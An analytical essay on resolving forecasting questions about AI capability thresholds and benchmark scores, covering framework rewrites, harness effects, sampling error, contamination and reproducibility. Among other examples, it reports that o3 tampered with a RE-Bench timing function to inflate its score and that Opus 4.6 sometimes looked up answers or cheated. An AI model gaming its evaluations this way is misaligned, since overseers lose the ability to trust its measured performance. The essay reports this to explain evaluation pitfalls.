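The old definition of High covered help for both novices and experts, while the new one covers only help for novices. A model that actually meets the new definition would therefore almost certainly have met the old one, but a model could have been High under the old definition because it helped experts and still fall short of the new one. In May no model had reached the new High, but that didn't show what grade OpenAI would have given under the old definition. By December OpenAI was treating several models as High.

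The word "treating" is a more serious objection to a YES. AI Digest had asked what OpenAI would report, and the company had reported that it lacked definitive evidence. A strict resolver could have answered NO for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Epoch AI's view that GPT-5.2 seems to meet the threshold would support a YES if the question were about the model's abilities, but it was about OpenAI's statements. However, the old framework also required OpenAI's staff to use judgement, and a company that applies a label and its safeguards has in an ordinary sense reported the label. The YES is defensible, although Metaculus' administrators still hadn't agreed to it in July 2026.

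The ruling raised the median respondent's average Brier score on the risk levels to 0.26. If the CBRN question had stayed annulled, the average would have been (0.16 + 0.1225) / 2, or about 0.14, which is clearly better than a coin toss.

### Why rewrites remove more NOs than YESes

When a framework rewrite annuls questions, it skews the remaining ones toward YES. A question with a deadline of December 31 can resolve YES as soon as the developer announces that the threshold has been reached, but it can resolve NO only when the year is over. A rewrite in the middle of the year therefore annuls every question except those that have already resolved YES.

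Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of declaring a threshold reached during the year, split equally between the two halves. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that it rewrites its framework at midyear in a way that annuls any question still open. (These numbers are illustrative.) The probabilities are then

P(YES) = 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.425

P(NO) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

P(annulled) = 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225

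Only questions that aren't annulled count, so the best forecast is 0.425 / 0.775, or about 55%, even though the initial chance of a declaration was 50%. If the rewrite were certain, every question that wasn't annulled would resolve YES, and the best forecast would be 100%.

Of the survey's four questions, three resolved YES, none resolved NO and one was annulled. The CBRN question would have been annulled too if the organisers hadn't changed their minds. Four questions are too few to establish a pattern, but anyone who finds that most resolved questions about capability thresholds were YESes should check how many others were annulled before concluding that developers reach thresholds faster than people expect.

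### Questions about ASL-3 and ASL-4

Anthropic has changed what its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) refer to, so a question such as "Will Anthropic reach ASL-3?" could be about a model's classification or a set of safeguards. In the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the levels classified models, as in "an ASL-3 model". From October 2024, an ASL standard meant a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds such as CBRN-3 determined which set a model needed.

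To exclude partial statements, a Manifold market required Anthropic to assert ASL-3 "without hedging". In its announcement of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said outright that it had activated the ASL-3 protections but left open whether the model needed them. The announcement meets the requirement if the assertion has to be about the protections, but not if it has to be about the model's abilities. A resolver therefore needs to know which claim Anthropic must make without hedging.

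The phrase also makes a YES less likely when a model is near a threshold, which is the case that worries people, because that is when developers are least able to speak without hedging. A market like this can stay at NO for months while the company applies its strongest safeguards to the model.

Questions about ASL-4 are hard to resolve because Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and changed the tiers. The earlier policy's CBRN-4 threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The next chemical and biological tier is now CB-2, which covers novel weapons. The two overlap, but a model might help a state produce a known weapon at scale without being able to design a new one. Questions written about "ASL-4" in 2025 therefore refer to a category with no exact successor, and Metaculus' question on Anthropic's numbered CBRN levels will stay open for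 another decade.

One solution is to ask about an equivalent. FutureSearch, a company whose software produces forecasts, has a machine-written page on whether Anthropic will make an "ASL-4-equivalent" determination before May 21, 2027. The question resolves YES if Anthropic formally and publicly states that a model has crossed CB-2, Cyber Tier 2 or the automated AI research threshold, or if it activates equivalent safeguards. Naming the thresholds makes this more precise than "ASL-4". But Cyber Tier 2 comes from a separate document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, and the automated research threshold can be met in a way that doesn't involve any particular model.

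### The filing of November 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Anthropic amended it twice in the following weeks, changing a paragraph on how fast its research was accelerating.

Zinner reports that in the original version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the amendment the same way and notes that Anthropic had not identified any current model as past the threshold. On November 10, according to Zinner, the company wrote that it had "made a determination that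 we have met this threshold". It based this determination on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also removed the sentence saying it had designated no current model as past the threshold.

Zinner's newsletter post is co-credited to a bot, so the quotation needs some support. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms that Anthropic amended its registration on November 10. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article based on a Gizmodo report, describes the same change between the two November versions. The accounts agree, but they are second-hand, and a resolver should read the filing before closing a question on it. The Commission keeps every version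 of a filing, so a resolver can easily check what the text was on a given day.

A day before the amendment, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two variants of one model. In their system card, Anthropic said that it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model didn't seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. These statements are compatible with the filing, because the threshold can also be met through the pace of progress across models. Anthropic's policy allows it to count either an observed or an expected doubling.

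Including expectations is sensible because a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is already finished, and in the filing Anthropic describes much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

But outsiders can't check an expectation as they would a measurement. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from discussing forecasts for future models. A determination like this can come before the capability exists, and it may turn out to be wrong even if nobody misreported anything.

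Independent evidence pointed in the same direction. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to AI itself. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. METR's range was wide, though, from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so it included values well short of a doubling.

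### What different questions would make of it

If the filing reads as Zinner quotes it, the answer to a forecasting question about it depends heavily on the wording.

| What a YES requires | Does the filing settle it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic states that it has met its automated AI research threshold | Yes |
| Anthropic reports that a particular model has met it | No, because it names no model |
| Anthropic reports in a system card that the threshold is met | No, because a share filing isn't a system card |
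| Anthropic says so "without hedging" | Arguable |
| Anthropic activates the next tier of safeguards | No |
| AI has in fact doubled Anthropic's pace of progress | No, because the determination rests on expectations |

The "without hedging" case could resolve either way. "We have met this threshold" is firm language for a company, but Anthropic also says in the filing that it is still assessing the underlying data, and it bases the claim on events that haven't happened. A resolver would have to decide whether those qualifications count as hedging when the conclusion itself is unqualified.

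If a question required a separate announcement, it would also resolve NO, at least at first. Zinner found nothing about the determination in the places a resolver would usually check, Anthropic's newsroom and its policy page. The latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August risk report.

The hardest case is FutureSearch's own question. FutureSearch concludes that the filing doesn't resolve it, because the determination is about the company and the question requires a statement about a model. That is correct on a literal reading. But the question lists the automated research threshold as one that a model can cross, and no single model could cross it by the route Anthropic used. A resolver might decide that the question's writer can't have meant to exclude the main way of meeting a threshold that the question names. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a contract, which favours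 the literal reading, but AI Digest's ruling on CBRN shows that resolvers sometimes accept a looser reading.

FutureSearch puts the chance of a YES at 78%, mostly because it expects Anthropic to activate new safeguards before the deadline. Under Anthropic's policy, these include ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and what it calls "eyes on everything", which means recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems. Anthropic aims in its roadmap to have comprehensive monitoring by January 1, 2027, and its next risk report is due around February.

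A forecaster who accepts that estimate should still allow for the looser reading. If there is a 20% chance that the resolver counts the filing itself, and a 78% chance of YES otherwise, the overall chance of YES is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 82%.

In the filing, however, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and it could introduce the measures gradually without announcing that a new tier was active. A similar ambiguity appeared before the end of November, when Anthropic slowed the development of new models by six weeks, with a review planned for January, and moved dozens of employees to safety work, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*. A delay isn't among the measures Zinner lists from the policy. Even though Anthropic's actions sound like a response to passing a threshold,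 a careful resolver wouldn't count the delay as activating the next tier unless Anthropic made the connection itself.

The thresholds may also change again before May 2027. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. If the update renames or merges the automated research threshold, the resolver will have to decide again what counts as "equivalent".

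## What a reported benchmark score measures

A reported benchmark score depends on the whole test set-up, and the model is only one part of it. This complicates benchmark questions, which look easier to resolve than questions about thresholds because someone can compare a number in a table with the cut-off instead of deciding what "cannot rule out" means.

The survey's question on SWE-bench Verified resolved at 80.9%, the score of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model gives this as the average of five runs on the 500 problems, with extended thinking (a long stretch of reasoning before the model answers) switched off. With thinking on, the average was 80.6%. *AI in 2025*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the same model 74% on SWE-bench. The gap is most likely due to a different harness, though FAR.AI may have meant another version of the benchmark. A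 question with a cut-off at 80% would resolve YES on Anthropic's number and NO on FAR.AI's.

### The conditions of a test

The harness alone can move a score by more than ten points. On a search test that Anthropic uses internally, Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% working alone. It scored 87.0% when the harness let it delegate searches to instances of Haiku 4.5, a lighter model, and 92.3% when those instances were also Opus 4.5. Anthropic could list any of these scores under "Claude Opus 4.5" in a launch table.

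Differences in harnesses also make scores harder to compare between companies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic lists Opus 4.5 at 59.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 58.1%, but the OpenAI model ran in OpenAI's own harness and on different machines. Anthropic found that tight memory limits crashed test environments, making Terminal-Bench results unreliable by up to 13%. Doubling the limits for every model it tested brought such errors below 1%.

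The number of attempts has a larger and more predictable effect. If a model solves a task with probability *q* on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. For example, a model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

A pass@5 score can't be converted back into a pass@1 score, because the average doesn't show how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model has a pass@5 of 71.7%. If it always solves the same 71.7% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 is also 71.7%. If every task is equally hard for it, its pass@1 is only about 22%. The actual pass@1 will be somewhere between these two figures.

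"Five trials" in a footnote can refer to different scoring procedures. Anthropic averaged its five runs of SWE-bench Verified, which estimates pass@1 more precisely than a single run would, without inflating it. Counting a problem as solved if any of the five runs succeeded would have inflated the score. In a third procedure, the harness produces several solutions and chooses one without using the answer key. Most people would count that as one attempt, since a user could do the same.

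Developers also choose how much computation a model may use, usually by limiting its tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Opus 4.5 scored 59.3% on Terminal-Bench with a thinking budget of 128,000 tokens and 57.8% with half that budget, a difference small enough to be chance. Budgets can still affect how a question resolves if its criteria mention them, as the survey's did. AI Digest excluded any system whose computation cost more than a human's wages for equally good work. In June 2026, six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one test from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Under the survey's rule, a correction like that could disqualify a score even if the score itself stayed the same.

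Developers sometimes don't run every task in a benchmark. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st*, a market that copied the survey's question, one trader complained that OpenAI reports on only 477 of the 500 problems. A model that scored 80% on those 477 would score 76.3% on the full set if it failed all 23 missing problems and 80.9% if it solved them all.

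Opus 4.5's own card reports a Cybench score of 82% on 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives Opus 4.5 89% on a subset of 35. These scores are equivalent to solving about 32 and 31 tasks, respectively. The seven-point gain seems to come mainly from Anthropic dropping four tasks that the model usually failed, although other settings may have changed too.

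A benchmark score also depends on how the answers are graded. BrowseComp-Plus, which tests research within a fixed collection of web documents, uses a second model as the grader. Anthropic rewrote the grading instructions because the original ones led the grader to reject correct answers. When Anthropic regraded GPT-5's existing answers, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 72.9%.

Partial credit can make a much bigger difference. Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 21% on a test of computer use, counting only fully completed tasks, and another reports 73%, giving partial credit. If each task has five equally weighted steps, and the second model gets each step right 73% of the time, independently of the others, it fully completes only 0.73⁵, or about 21%, of the tasks. The two models could therefore be equally good. But real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, which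 would raise the second model's rate of full completion above 21%, so it could also be well ahead. Finding out which is true requires scoring both models under the same rule.

### How the survey's resolver ruled

AI Digest had to decide which of these conditions to accept on each benchmark. It generally let AI systems use tools, harnesses and other aids as long as these gave them no systematic unfair advantage over the humans they were compared with. What this rule meant for repeated attempts depended on the benchmark.

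| Benchmark | Attempts accepted | Reason | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One | Engineers fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | One | Human testers apparently had one try and no access to the scoring | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Up to ten | Competition teams can usually submit several answers, but not unlimited ones | 82% |
| RE-Bench | Several, within the cost limit | Human participants could also see their scores as they worked | 1.13 |

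On SWE-bench Verified, this rule excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for o3. The exclusion depends on Binksmith and colleagues' statement that the figure was a best-of-five score. AI Digest didn't apply the exclusion consistently, since the table in Epoch AI's analysis of the results, which AI Digest helped to write, still gives 71.7% as the level after o3. If the exclusion is right, the level at the end of December 2024 was 62%, and progress over 2025 was about 19 points. With o3's score as the baseline, progress was about 9 points.

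*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland's review of a scenario he co-wrote, uses the same baseline. The scenario's writers had predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and Lifland called the progress surprisingly slow. If the 72% was the best of five attempts, part of the apparent slowness comes from comparing it with a single-attempt score. OpenAI's coding model codex-1 reached almost 84% with eight attempts, so a reader who accepted repeated attempts could call the same prediction nearly correct.

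Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 covers five tasks, but the survey and Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* were about all seven. To lift the seven-task score to 1.2, the next range on Manifold, the model would have needed an average of about 1.38 on the missing two. To fall below 1.0, it would have needed an average under 0.68. Both are possible, because the tasks' estimated maximum scores, as listed by Epoch AI, range from 1.25 to 2.53. The second decimal place of 1.13 therefore means very little, but accepting the score was reasonable when the alternative was no answer.

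For Cybench, Anthropic says that it didn't run one of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure and time constraints. Planned Obsolescence describes the result as 32 out of 39 correct. The arithmetic fits, although Anthropic reports an average success rate on single attempts, which need not be a count of solved tasks. Filling in the missing task would give 32 or 33 out of 40, or 80% to 82.5%. Either would fall in the same range, 30 to 34 tasks, in Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*

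The rule on attempts matters more here, because the survey accepted up to ten attempts per task and the 82% came from one. More attempts could not have lowered Opus 4.5's score, so 82% is a minimum under the survey's rules. The median forecast of 62% was therefore too low by at least 20 points, and possibly by much more. Anthropic argues that repeated runs are also the more realistic test, because a motivated attacker would keep trying.

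OSWorld was the hardest to settle because its maintainers had replaced the original version with a revised one, OSWorld-Verified. In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, Lifland wrote that the question should follow his best estimate of performance on the original, and that he might otherwise annul it. One trader compared the two versions and found no constant difference in scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI agent that had reached 36% with 100 steps fell to about 31%.

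AI Digest's first figure was 66.3%, which matches Anthropic's score for Opus 4.5. The later 72.6% seems to have come from a system built around models rather than a single model. A trader who had bet the wrong way wrote that he had misread the criteria, which covered systems and turned out to allow OSWorld-Verified. He had also checked whether the system's "N=10" setting meant ten attempts, and concluded that it didn't because the system couldn't check its work against the grader.

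The change moved Manifold's answer from the 60–70% range to the 70–80% range, where traders had put 83% of the probability. It also moved the result from below the human baseline of 72.4% to 0.2 points above it. The claim that AI overtook computer science students on OSWorld in 2025 would therefore depend on that margin and on a ruling about which version counts.

### Sampling error at a cut-off of 80%

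Even with every condition fixed, a score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate. If a model's true success rate on tasks of some kind is *p*, and a benchmark contains *n* such tasks drawn at random, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

About two-thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the true rate, and about 95% fall within two. For a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.809 × 0.191 / 500) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points. For a score of 32 out of 39, it is √(0.821 × 0.179 / 39) = 0.061, or about 6.1 percentage points.

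Suppose one question asks whether any model will reach 80% on SWE-bench Verified and another asks the same about Cybench. Both resolve YES, the first by 0.9 points and the second by 2.1. If we know nothing else about the models, the chance that the true success rate is below 80% is about 30% in the first case and 37% in the second. The Cybench result is weaker evidence despite its larger margin, because the benchmark has so few tasks that one more failure would have brought the score down to 79.5%.

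This is uncertainty about the model's ability on similar tasks. A forecaster on launch day faces a different uncertainty. The 500 problems are the same for every model, so only the model's performance on them varies between runs. Suppose a model always solves 360 of them, never solves 50, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 90. Its expected score is 81%. The standard error of one run is √(90 × 0.25) = 4.7 problems, or just under 1 point, and averaging five runs reduces it to about 0.4. A five-run average of 80.9% is therefore fairly unlikely to fall below 80% if the same company repeats the evaluation in the same conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would solve 80% of new problems.

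Developers don't always say whether their error bars describe performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on that kind of work in general. Anthropic gives its higher Terminal-Bench score as 59.27% ± 1.34%, from 1,335 trials. The formula gives 1.34 points when *n* is 1,335. But Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Anthropic ran each one 15 times, and repeating a task teaches us little about how the model would do on a different one. With *n* = 89, the standard error is about 5.2 points. The published error bar is therefore too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general, though wider than necessary for a claim about these 89 tasks.

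The formula also assumes that tasks are independent. SWE-bench problems come from a limited set of popular Python projects, so a model that knows one project well will do well on the group of problems drawn from it, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The formula doesn't account for differences between harnesses either. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic's figure and FAR.AI's differ by about four standard errors.

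If ten equally good systems each have a run-to-run error of 1 point, the highest of their ten scores will be about 1.5 points above their common average. A question about the best result on a leaderboard therefore tends to resolve on a lucky run, and this upward bias grows with the number of companies and settings. Forecasters should include the bias when they predict the top score and subtract it when they use that score to estimate how good the best model is.

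### Contaminated and faulty tasks

Anthropic describes an example of contamination from AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems and solutions are widely available online. Opus 4.5 worked through a probability question and arrived at the fraction 27903/32768. The final step was to add the numerator and denominator, which gives 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the official answer. Its reasoning contained a mistake, and the correct answer seems to have come from memorization.

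Anthropic tried to keep benchmark material out of its training data. It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with one, or contained the marker strings that some benchmarks include so that they can be filtered out. Rephrased questions and solutions still got through. Such contamination raises scores, and outsiders can rarely tell by how much.

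Faulty tasks usually push scores down. On the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer service test, company policy forbids changes to the cheapest tickets, and the test's designers expected the model to refuse such requests. Opus 4.5 found that customers could upgrade to a better cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change their flights. The grader marked this as a failure. Anthropic corrected this and other errors and sent its corrections to the test's designers. Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4.5 had both scored 70% on the original version. On the corrected version, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5's score on the original version as 67.9%, so a forecasting question about its score on this section could have had three different official answers on the same day.

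In an audit published on February 23, 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at between 5% and 10% and doubted that flawed questions had held scores down to around 80%. The audit makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because models have evidently passed some of the faulty tests. The models that Epoch AI ran had together solved 87% of the problems, and only about 84% are left once the faulty ones are removed. Passing a test that rejects correct solutions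 may be a sign of contamination, since a model that has memorized the original fix will reproduce the details the test checks for.

Without the faulty problems, Opus 4.5's score would be roughly between 77% and 97%. Its reported 80.9% is equivalent to solving 404.5 of the 500 problems. If it failed every faulty problem, it solved 404.5 of the other 418, or 97%. If it passed all the faulty ones, it solved 322.5 of the 418, or 77%. The true figure is probably closer to 97%, because OpenAI looked for faults in problems that models tended to fail. But that choice also biases the corrected score upwards, because tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

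### The published score or the corrected one

The survey's organisers said they would adjust or disqualify a score if there was evidence that contamination had substantially increased it. They didn't specify how they would adjust a score, and OpenAI's audit shows why doing so would be difficult. The audit gives evidence of contamination, which would justify lowering scores, and of faulty tests, which would justify raising them, but it gives no figure for the net effect on any particular model. A resolver who had received the audit in December 2025 could have disqualified almost every score on the leaderboard or left them all alone, and it is hard to see a principled option in between. The audit actually came out after the year's questions had been settled.

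Developers' own corrections are usually smaller. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and March 2026, after improving its methods for catching cases where the model had found the answers online or cheated in some other way. The model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Its score on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

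A corrected score is a new measurement that depends on how the developer handles flagged answers. For the single-agent BrowseComp score, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers as wrong. For a multi-agent version of the same test, it blocked the leaked material and reran 11 flagged problems, and the system solved eight of them without that material. If Anthropic had also rerun the three single-agent problems this way, some of the new answers might have been correct.

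The published score is usually a better basis for resolving a question than an audit, because it is public by the deadline, while an audit may arrive months later and cover only some of the models. It makes sense to accept corrections that the developer publishes before the question resolves, as long as they concern the same version of the test. Switching to a repaired version would change the question and penalize forecasters who had correctly accounted for the old version's faults. If a τ²-bench question had been resolved using the repaired version, a forecaster who predicted about 70% because they had noticed the loophole would have been 18 points off.

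A corrected score, where there is one, is a better measure of how good the models are. Using it can change whether a forecast looks too high or too low. The survey's median forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high as a prediction of the published score. But if the benchmark's true ceiling was close to 84%, the same forecast may have been too low as an estimate of how many of the sound problems a model could solve.

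## Reproducing a developer's results

Anthropic cut Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score by a quarter of a point after checking its own work. Outsiders who doubt a score may lack the model, the tasks or the software needed to check it, and if they do get a different number, it can be hard to tell which is wrong.

### Three kinds of check

People use the word "reproduce" for at least three different checks:

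- An exact rerun repeats the same test on the same version of the model, under the same conditions. It can expose a mistake or a lucky run.
- A comparable test runs the released model on the same benchmark, or a similar one, in the outsider's own harness. It measures what other people can get out of the model, but a lower score doesn't prove that the developer's was wrong.
- A records check doesn't require running the model. The outsider reads the developer's transcripts, logs and calculations and judges whether they support the published claim.

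| Check | What the outsider needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | The same model version, harness, prompts, tasks, grader and budget | Unreleased or withdrawn versions, private tasks, most of the settings |
| Comparable test | Access to the released model, public tasks, a working harness and grader, money | A version without safeguards, the developer's budget |
| Records check | Transcripts, raw results and the people who ran the test | Permission to see them and to publish what they show |

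Developers often test versions that nobody else can use. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it gave outside assessors early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) as well as the models it planned to launch. METR tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days and saw only some of OpenAI's internal results. OpenAI has since noted on the card that the system is no longer in production, so following METR's method exactly would no longer be enough to repeat its work.

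Safeguards cause a similar problem. Anthropic ran its two-day weapons-planning trial on a version of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and an outsider who repeated the trial with the public version would mostly learn how often it refuses. Private tasks are another obstacle. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that without an example, readers can't tell whether the questions call for recalling facts or for planning.

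A records check can catch errors that an exact rerun would repeat. In one of METR's RE-Bench tasks, a model has to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. METR found that o3 had tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timing functions to record an implausibly short runtime. METR scored successful cheating as zero. Anyone who reran the task and trusted the automatic score could have reproduced the inflated result.

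### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's score began in December 2024, when OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in a livestream that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", while every model then available scored below 2%. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on an answer. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, published its own result of about 10% for the released model.

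One of the three candidate explanations was compute. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says the 25% was probably an upper bound achieved by a version with more computing power behind it than the public one. TechCrunch also noticed that the results OpenAI published in December included a lower bound that matched Epoch's figure. OpenAI had therefore published both numbers, but people remembered Chen's.

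The model had changed as well. *OpenAI's o3* (TechRepublic) describes the December version as a prerelease model, and *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed. Epoch also used an updated release of the problem set and said that its testing set-up probably differed from OpenAI's.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between the scores of 25% and 10%. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which form the core of the benchmark. On 300 problems, the standard errors of the two scores are 2.5 and 1.7 points, so the gap is about five times their combined standard error. If each test had used only half the problems, the gap would still be more than three times the combined standard error.

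It is still unclear how much each of the three changes contributed to the gap. Separating their effects would require changing one thing at a time, for example by running the released o3 on the original problems with the December budget. Outsiders could run the released model but not the one Chen was describing. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the best result in Epoch's own figures is about 19%, which would reduce the gap to 6 points.

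It is also unclear whether OpenAI's access to the problems raised o3's score. Binksmith and colleagues noted that OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all but 50 held-out problems. If that access had helped o3, the model should have done worse on those 50 than on the rest. But a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 points, so comparing the two scores would reveal only a large advantage.

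OpenAI's claim could still be true, because a laboratory can reach 25% with a version and a budget that it never offers to customers. The December figure was informative for forecasting what AI companies could do, but too high for forecasting what a paying user would get in April, at 2.5 times Epoch's first measurement.

Scores on FrontierMath kept rising, and the best reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones might last a year or two. Epoch has built FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of research problems that no one had solved. Nobody can leak an answer key because none exists. A claimed solution is also easier to check than a percentage score, since a mathematician can examine it without access to the model, its harness or its budget.

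### Comparisons across many models

The o3 case became famous because the gap was large, so it can't show how often such gaps occur. Epoch AI's comparison on the science test GPQA Diamond, which mostly reproduced developers' scores, is more systematic but covers only eight models, one per developer.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
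| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The figure for Mistral Large came from a third party, because Mistral hadn't published one. Six of the seven developers that did publish a score reported a higher one than Epoch measured, and the average difference across all seven was about 1.1 points. If each developer's score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of a small upward bias.

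The test could also have missed larger biases. Epoch's standard errors run from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer would have had to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant. Epoch also included only the best-performing model it had tested from each developer, which left out the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its 10-point gap.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, is less reassuring. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Among the rest, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That share rose to 52% (94 of 181) among groups in which several organisations had reported the same metric.

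That 52% is not a failure rate. The threshold doesn't account for sampling error, so some of the disagreements are noise. The results people choose to repeat are also unlikely to be typical. And the count doesn't show whether developers had the higher scores, or even whether a developer reported either score.

Reuel and colleagues also checked for the settings needed to rerun an evaluation. At least one was missing from 96.5% of results. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. On benchmarks where models act as agents, every result lacked a record of the evaluation plan and limits.

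For the 180 combinations that both a developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The zero may partly reflect how the database collects results, since developers sometimes put their settings in footnotes or appendices. Anthropic, for example, published token budgets for Opus 4.5. But a reader who relies on the score tables would miss those settings too.

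*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, found that 22 of the developers had copied at least some of their rivals' scores from other reports. Eight had rerun all the models under one set-up, and eight reports included a test by a third party. A copied score can look like confirmation of the original, although nobody has repeated the measurement.

These studies don't establish a general rate at which developers' results fail to reproduce, and no such rate exists. Calculating one would require a random sample of results, an agreed margin of error, and access to the versions that developers tested.

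### Why outsiders get different scores

An independent score isn't necessarily the correct one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model with published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The whole gap came from different harnesses.

Choices such as prompt and temperature now matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied both for one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce on 198 questions. But on SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

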